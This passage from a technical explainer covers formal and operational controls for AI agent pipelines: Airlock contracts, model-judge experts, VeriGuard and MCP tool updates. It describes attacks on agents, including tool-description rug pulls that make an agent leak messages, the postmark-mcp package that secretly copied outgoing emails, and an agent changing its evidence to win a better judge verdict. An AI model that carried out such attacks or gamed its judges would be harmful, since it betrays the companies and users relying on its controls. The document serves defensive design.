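The modules would be incompatible if the currency server charged each conversion directly to the company's payment account. The payment module relies on every charge having a ledger entry, but these charges would have none. The company would have to revise the payment module to include them or verify both modules together.

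Even with the theorem, someone must still prove that the contract starts correctly, that the control step preserves its clauses, and that the clauses provide the intended protection. A new record that links modules also needs its own proof. For instance, the company might record which quote the payer used for each payment. It will always be true that the server issued that quote, but the quote can become invalid without any change to the record.

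Ciliberto and colleagues have published formal definitions and proofs in Lean 4, with explicit assumptions. Lean has checked that the conclusions follow from those assumptions, but it cannot check whether a real payment service stays within its limits or whether a particular company has isolated its agent.

### Clauses that need judgement

No formula can decide whether a hotel suits a family. For such questions, the parties choose an *expert* when they sign the contract. The expert can be a person or a language model with a fixed prompt, and its verdict counts as true under the contract. In the travel example, the agent may book only hotels the expert has rated at least 7 out of 10.

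The Airlock records each verdict and returns the same one if the agent asks again with the same evidence, so the agent can't repeat a question until it gets the answer it wants. In the example, the agency's preferred hotel gets a 5, and asking again doesn't change it.

The agent might still get a different verdict by changing the evidence. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties specify what the expert sees, limit repeated attempts and test the expert on difficult and hostile examples.

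In the invoice pipeline, an expert that reads the original email could decide whether invoice 1042 replaces an earlier one. Like any model judge, it can be wrong. If it wrongly answers "no", the payer can prove that the contract permits a second payment for the same goods.

### More than one agent

The construction covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues count every process that runs on the agent's behalf as part of the agent, so the company could put the reader, the checker and the payer in one Airlock as a single agent. The payment clauses would then hold regardless of what the three wrote to each other. But the contract would not show which of them had caused a problem. And unless it had a clause about replaced invoices, a dropped note could still lead to a double payment.

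If the vendor and the accounting firm run their agents on their own servers, a single Airlock cannot isolate all three. The company would need a way to connect several contracts, so that one agent's proven guarantee satisfies the next agent's assumption. It would also need to keep track of where data came from as it moves between Airlocks, which is the problem CONTINUITY addresses.

Shared resources cause another difficulty. Suppose two payers run in separate Airlocks with separate ledgers but draw on the same budget. Each ledger shows that the company has spent $7,000 of its $12,000, and each payer proves that it can spend another $4,995. The two payments bring the total to $16,990. Each tool model should have allowed for payments through the other Airlock, but then neither payer could have proved that its payment was safe. The company could give each payer half of the remaining $5,000,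 but neither could then pay the invoice.

Ciliberto and colleagues leave shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) already splits token and tool-call budgets across handoffs, but it uses fixed rules about which calls may come next instead of a proof for each call.

### Checking a policy once in advance

A company can also prove something about its policy before the agent starts and then use that policy for every call. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, do this in five steps:

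1. A user describes a security rule in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies actions, along with preconditions and postconditions for the function.
3. The system asks the user about ambiguities and tests the function.
4. A program called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies its conditions. If the proof fails, the language model revises the code or the conditions.
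5. When the agent proposes an action, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data, and the function gives its verdict.

This avoids finding a new proof for each call, but it adds a language model to the trusted base. Even a function that correctly denies payments above $5,000 will allow a proposed payment of $5,040 if the model in step 5 reads the amount as $4,995. In an Airlock, by contrast, the proof covers the exact arguments the tool receives.

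Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. Without a defence, attacks succeeded between 49.9% and 63.7% of the time on average, depending on the model. None succeeded with VeriGuard, but none succeeded either when a language model directly judged whether an action followed the policy.

VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more of their tasks. Completion rates were 85.1% versus 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 67.3% versus 51.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the proof stopped any attacks, though the proof could rule out errors that the tests missed.

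What happens after a refusal also mattered. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers compared these responses:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

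The best result came from blocking the call and telling the agent why, which is also what an Airlock does.

More recent systems verify other parts in advance. *Tether* (2026) includes machine-checked proofs for a policy engine that tracks earlier actions, and Concordat checks an agent's protocol when the developer defines it.

The company could combine advance proofs with an Airlock. If it proved once that a policy allows only calls that preserve the clauses, the agent could reuse that proof for every call the policy allows and would need a new one only for unusual calls, such as the €900 hotel night. VeriGuard's proofs would not be enough, because they show that a function meets its postconditions but not that every call it allows keeps the company within budget.

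## What happens to the guarantees when a component changes?

A proof about a payment policy, an approval of a tool and a measured success rate all describe components as they were on a particular day. The parties that run those components can change them the next day, and the pipeline will usually keep running. Four kinds of change could void the contracts in the invoice pipeline:

| What changes | Example | What it can void |
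|---|---|---|
| A tool's description | The currency server rewrites the description of `convert` | The staff's approval of the text that the checker's model reads |
| A tool's behaviour, behind the same description | `convert` starts to return cents | Any contract that relies on the tool's results |
| The model version | The vendor moves the reader to a newer model | The reader's measured reliability |
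| The protocol version | The host adopts a new version of MCP | Assumptions about delivery, such as E3 |

### A new description

Tools change for many ordinary reasons. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists 18 update patterns among 515 MCP servers, from rewording a description to adding, removing or replacing tools. But an operator can also wait until users have approved a harmless tool and then make it harmful, which security researchers call a *rug pull*. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description made the agent leak WhatsApp messages that it could read through a different, trusted server.

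The public registry of MCP servers would not reveal such a swap because it does not keep versions of tool definitions (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026). It does contain a short description of each server. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) found that 3.3% of these descriptions changed within 30 days. Past changes were a poor guide to later ones. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most would have caught only about 20% of later description changes among servers already in the registry. Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes. The study did not cover the tool descriptions that models read, which may change more or less often.

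The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives a host two ways to keep its tool list current, and both depend on the server. One is a change notice. A server that has declared support for these notices SHOULD send one to subscribed clients when its tool list changes. The notice contains no details of the change, so the client has to fetch the list again. A dishonest server can withhold the notice.

The other is a caching time, `ttlMs`, which the server must include with each list. If the value is 300,000 milliseconds, the client can reuse the list for five minutes, after which it should fetch the list again when it needs it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the value a hint because the server may change its tools sooner, although Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in announcing the feature that clients would know exactly how long a list stays fresh. For up to five minutes, the checker's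 model could read the old description while the server ran new code. If the client cannot reach the server, it may keep using the old list for longer.

Neither mechanism compares the new list with the one the company's staff approved. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of their 12 set-ups made this comparison either, and that each fetched the list at most once per session. An agent that started a new session would read a changed description with no sign that it had changed.

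Applications can make the same mistake with other files. Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor. Researchers had a user approve a harmless configuration file, then added a malicious command to it, and Cursor did not ask for approval again.

### Pinning and signing

A host can detect a changed description by storing its *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the text. Even a small edit produces a different hash. *Pinning* works like this:

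1. When the staff approve a tool, the host puts its full definition into a standard form and stores the hash.
2. Each time the host fetches the list, it computes the hash again.
3. If the hash has changed, the host withholds the tool from the model until someone has reviewed the new text.

Pinning works even if the server is dishonest, because the host does the comparison. It also raises an alarm when an operator merely corrects a spelling mistake. The host should pin the server's general instructions too, since they can enter the context the same way.

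*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. The tool's provider signs the whole definition, including the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature and compares the definition with the last one the user approved. It asks for approval again if the version is new or the contents have changed under the same version number. An impostor who copies the definition cannot produce the provider's signature, as long as the client got the provider's key from a source it trusts.

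A signature does not show that a new version is harmless. A dishonest operator of the currency server can sign its own poisoned description, and the company is then protected only if a person spots the problem in the approval dialog. A definition can also include a hash of the formal interface behind the tool, so that changing that interface requires a new version, but the code can still change while the interface stays the same.

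| Mechanism | Honest operator rewrites the description | Dishonest operator swaps it | Impostor copies the definition | Code changes but the definition does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change notice | Detects it if the operator sends one | No | No | No |
| Caching time | Only prompts a new fetch | Only prompts a new fetch | No | No |
| Pinned hash | Detects it | Detects it | No | No |
| ETDI | Detects it | Presents it to the user for approval | Detects it | Only if the declared interface changes |

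### New behaviour behind the same description

The last column describes a real case. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on `postmark-mcp`, a package on the software registry npm that let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service for other companies' software. Fifteen earlier versions had worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the package's developer a hidden copy of every outgoing email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

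Postmark had nothing to do with the package, which used its name without permission. The developer later deleted it from npm, but that did not remove copies already installed. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day had leaked. It based that figure on guesses about how many organisations used the package and how many emails they sent. The Hacker News (2025) put total downloads at 1,643.

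Pinning the tool's description would not have revealed the change. According to Koi, nothing else in the package changed, so the description and its hash stayed the same. The agent made the same calls as before, and the server still reported success. The server added the hidden recipient only after receiving the call, so the host's trace did not show it.

A company that stayed on version 1.0.15 of the mail server until someone had reviewed the next version could have found the added line. But a company can pin code this way only for servers it runs itself, and the currency server runs on its operator's machines. Restricting the mail server's network access would not have stopped the copies, because they went out through the same email service as the genuine messages. Koi advised users to search their email logs for the hidden address.

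A tool's behaviour can change even when the version does not. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 tools on 16 published servers for eleven weeks with the versions pinned, and the responses of 7 tools changed.

Their system, ProbeID, looks for such changes directly. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID records its responses to a set of test inputs. Later it secretly picks some of those inputs, sends them again and compares the responses. One test used 32 inputs at a time. For eight tools where the test inputs could reveal the difference, ProbeID wrongly accepted an altered tool in 0.6% of trials. For two other tools, no input in the set could reveal the difference, and ProbeID always accepted the altered version.

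ProbeID would have missed the change in `postmark-mcp`, because the hidden copy did not affect the response. It is also hard to use on some tools in the invoice pipeline, because the correct exchange rate keeps changing and every test of the payment tool would make a payment unless the server offered a test mode.

### When is a replacement safe?

If the company knows what has changed, it can apply the refinement rule. A new component can replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Here are two possible replacements for the currency server:

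| | Current server | Safe replacement | Unsafe replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | The currencies are euros and dollars | The currencies are any two of 30, including euros and dollars | The currencies are any two of 30, including euros and dollars |
| Guarantees | The rate is at most an hour old, and the amount is in whole units of the currency, such as 4,995.00 dollars | The rate is at most ten minutes old, and the amount is in the same units | The rate is at most ten minutes old, and the amount is in cents |

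The safe replacement accepts everything the old server accepted, and any reply it gives would also have been acceptable from the old one, so the rest of the pipeline can stay as it is. The unsafe replacement has the same improvements but fails the rule because of its units. For an invoice of €4,500, it returns 499,500. This fits the output schema, which requires only a number, but the checker would compare it with the $5,000 on the order and reject a valid invoice.

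Pinning could give the opposite result in both cases. The safe replacement would probably need a new description listing its extra currencies, which would trigger an alarm. The unsafe one could keep the old description ("Convert an amount at the current exchange rate") and so would not trigger an alarm.

The refinement rule covers only what the contract mentions. If an email tool's contract had guaranteed only that each message reaches its addressee, version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` would have passed. It would have failed if the contract had also guaranteed that the tool sends messages to nobody else. The contract for the currency server could likewise guarantee that the server's definition matches the approved hash, since a replacement could return correct exchange rates and still have a poisoned description.

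The rule compares written contracts, so it does not establish whether the new server keeps its contract. If the operator does not disclose the server's code, the company can check this only by testing the server.

### A new model version

A success rate holds only for the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents the company measured it on.

Suppose the reader extracts details correctly from 98% of typed invoices and 80% of scanned ones. If 10% of invoices are scans, its overall accuracy is 96.2%. If a new supplier's mail raises the share of scans to half, accuracy falls to 89%, although nobody has changed the reader.

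Now suppose the share of scans stays at 10% and the vendor installs a new model that succeeds on 99% of typed invoices and 70% of scans. The overall success rate is 96.1%, almost the same as before, but the reader now fails on 30% of scans instead of 20%. A test that measured only the overall rate would barely show this increase.

The effect of replacing a model depends on whether the system needs both agents to succeed or only one, because agents can fail on the same tasks. In the two-agent experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, each agent did slightly better on its own when the second used Google's model instead of the same model as the first, but the share of missions in which both succeeded fell from 59.7% to 58.3%. That drop could be due to chance, but it still shows that a company cannot tell whether an upgrade helps a chain by testing the upgraded agent alone. The same swap would raise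 the success rate from 63.7% to 66.9% in a system that needs only one of the two agents to succeed.

A model can change without the company's knowledge. Eight of the 18 model names that Shaikh and Montaruli used had no date, so the provider could later serve a different version under the same name. The company can ask its suppliers to use dated versions, and it can repeat its tests before accepting a new version.

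A spending limit that an Airlock enforces does not lapse in this way, because it holds for every agent.

### A new protocol version

If a client and a server support different versions of MCP, the mismatch usually shows up at once. Each request now includes the client's MCP version, and a server that does not support it returns an error.

A change to a protocol's rules can void an assumption without causing any error. Assumption E3, for example, fails when a client resends a payment call after a lost connection. Before July 2026, the client could instead reconnect and receive the rest of the reply. That month's release of the Model Context Protocol removed this feature, so a company that upgraded could pay an invoice twice even though its agents, tools and descriptions had not changed.

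The new release schedule gives companies some time to look for such problems. Delimarsky and Soria Parra set 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. The main client libraries should offer test versions a month and a half before each release, and the maintainers will accept only critical fixes in the last month. Under a separate policy, features that the maintainers plan to remove must stay available for at least twelve months. Each company's own staff have to check the list of changes, because nobody outside the company knows which features its contracts depend on.

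### Who answers for a broken assumption?

Shaikh and Montaruli asked this question in practice. They sent five security reports to four organisations whose software passes tool definitions to agents. The organisations rejected all five:

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of an MCP software kit | Tools that change after approval | The host should review tool calls; a notice that the attacker controls offers no protection |
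| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on information exactly as it receives it and is the wrong place to validate it |
| LangChain | A function that skips schema validation for all MCP tools | The function works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Schemas that change | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
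| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users choose which servers to trust and should vet them like any other outside service |

(deepset also agreed to make its documentation clearer.)

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer accepts responsibility. But several of the replies do name a responsible party, which is whoever builds the application or connects the server. Published rules and guidance point in a similar direction:

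| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Server operator | Most of MCP's strict rules, such as validating inputs; SHOULD announce changes if it has declared support for notices |
| Client or host | Mostly recommendations under MCP, such as asking for confirmation of sensitive operations |
| Company that deploys the system | According to the NSA, should review server code strictly, keep an inventory of tools and their versions, restrict what each tool can reach, treat every output as untrusted and log every call |

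OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists tool poisoning as MCP03 among its main MCP risks for 2025. The NSA also applies OWASP's general standard for secure applications, and recommends tying each message to a time and context so that nobody can replay it. David C's rule, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also makes system designers responsible for reducing a model's privileges.

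None of these duties specifies who must notice when a tool description changes. MCP's rules on tools and caching do not require a client to compare a new definition with the approved one. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often change its capabilities without new approval, and that users may never learn of the change. A "client" can also combine one firm's framework with another firm's application, and the protocol does not divide the client's duties between them.

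The vendors have a reasonable case. The kit's maintainers are right that notices cannot prevent an attack, because a dishonest server would not announce its own. A library cannot reliably tell a poisoned description from good documentation, as Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner showed. MCP requires the server to validate inputs, so LangChain broke no protocol rule by leaving validation to the server. A malicious server that a company runs without restrictions on its own computers can do harm without misleading a model.

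Their case is weaker for remote servers. A company might trust the currency server to supply exchange rates but not to influence payments, and calling a server "trusted" does not separate the two. Reviewing tool calls also has limits. The calls to `postmark-mcp` looked normal, and most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined had no blocking approval step.

The vendors' arguments also apply poorly to pinning. Comparing two hashes takes very little computation, requires no judgement about what a description means, and leaves the decision to the application's developer. Frameworks already receive every definition, so they could offer this check even if vetting servers remains the user's job.

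The company could then assign each assumption to a party that is able to check it:

| Assumption | Who can check it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's definition is the approved one | The host, with support from the framework | Pin it and withhold changed tools |
| The server's code keeps its contract | The server's operator, or the company if it runs the server | Review each version before using it |
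| The agent is as reliable as in the tests | The agent's builder and the company | Fix the model version and test again after a change |
| A repeated call does not pay twice | The payment server's operator | Recognise the invoice number |

It may still be unclear who is responsible for some losses. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) study four conditions for assigning responsibility to individual people or agents: anyone held responsible must have contributed to the outcome, no one's share of responsibility may exceed how much of the outcome they could foresee, someone must bear a meaningful share, and the shares must add up to the whole. They prove that, in their mathematical model, no scheme can meet all four conditions once the AI agents are sufficiently autonomous and people and agents influence each other in a loop. Roughly, if nobody can foresee much of the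 outcome, the shares they may fairly bear add up to less than the whole.

The theorem depends on the model's definitions of autonomy and foresight. A simple chain such as the invoice pipeline has no such loop unless staff and agents also respond to each other. But the company can face a similar problem when updates by two suppliers, each harmless on its own, combine to cause a wrong payment that neither supplier could have predicted. The firms could agree in advance who will bear such a loss. That drops the foresight condition, as an insurer does when it agrees to pay for accidents it cannot predict.
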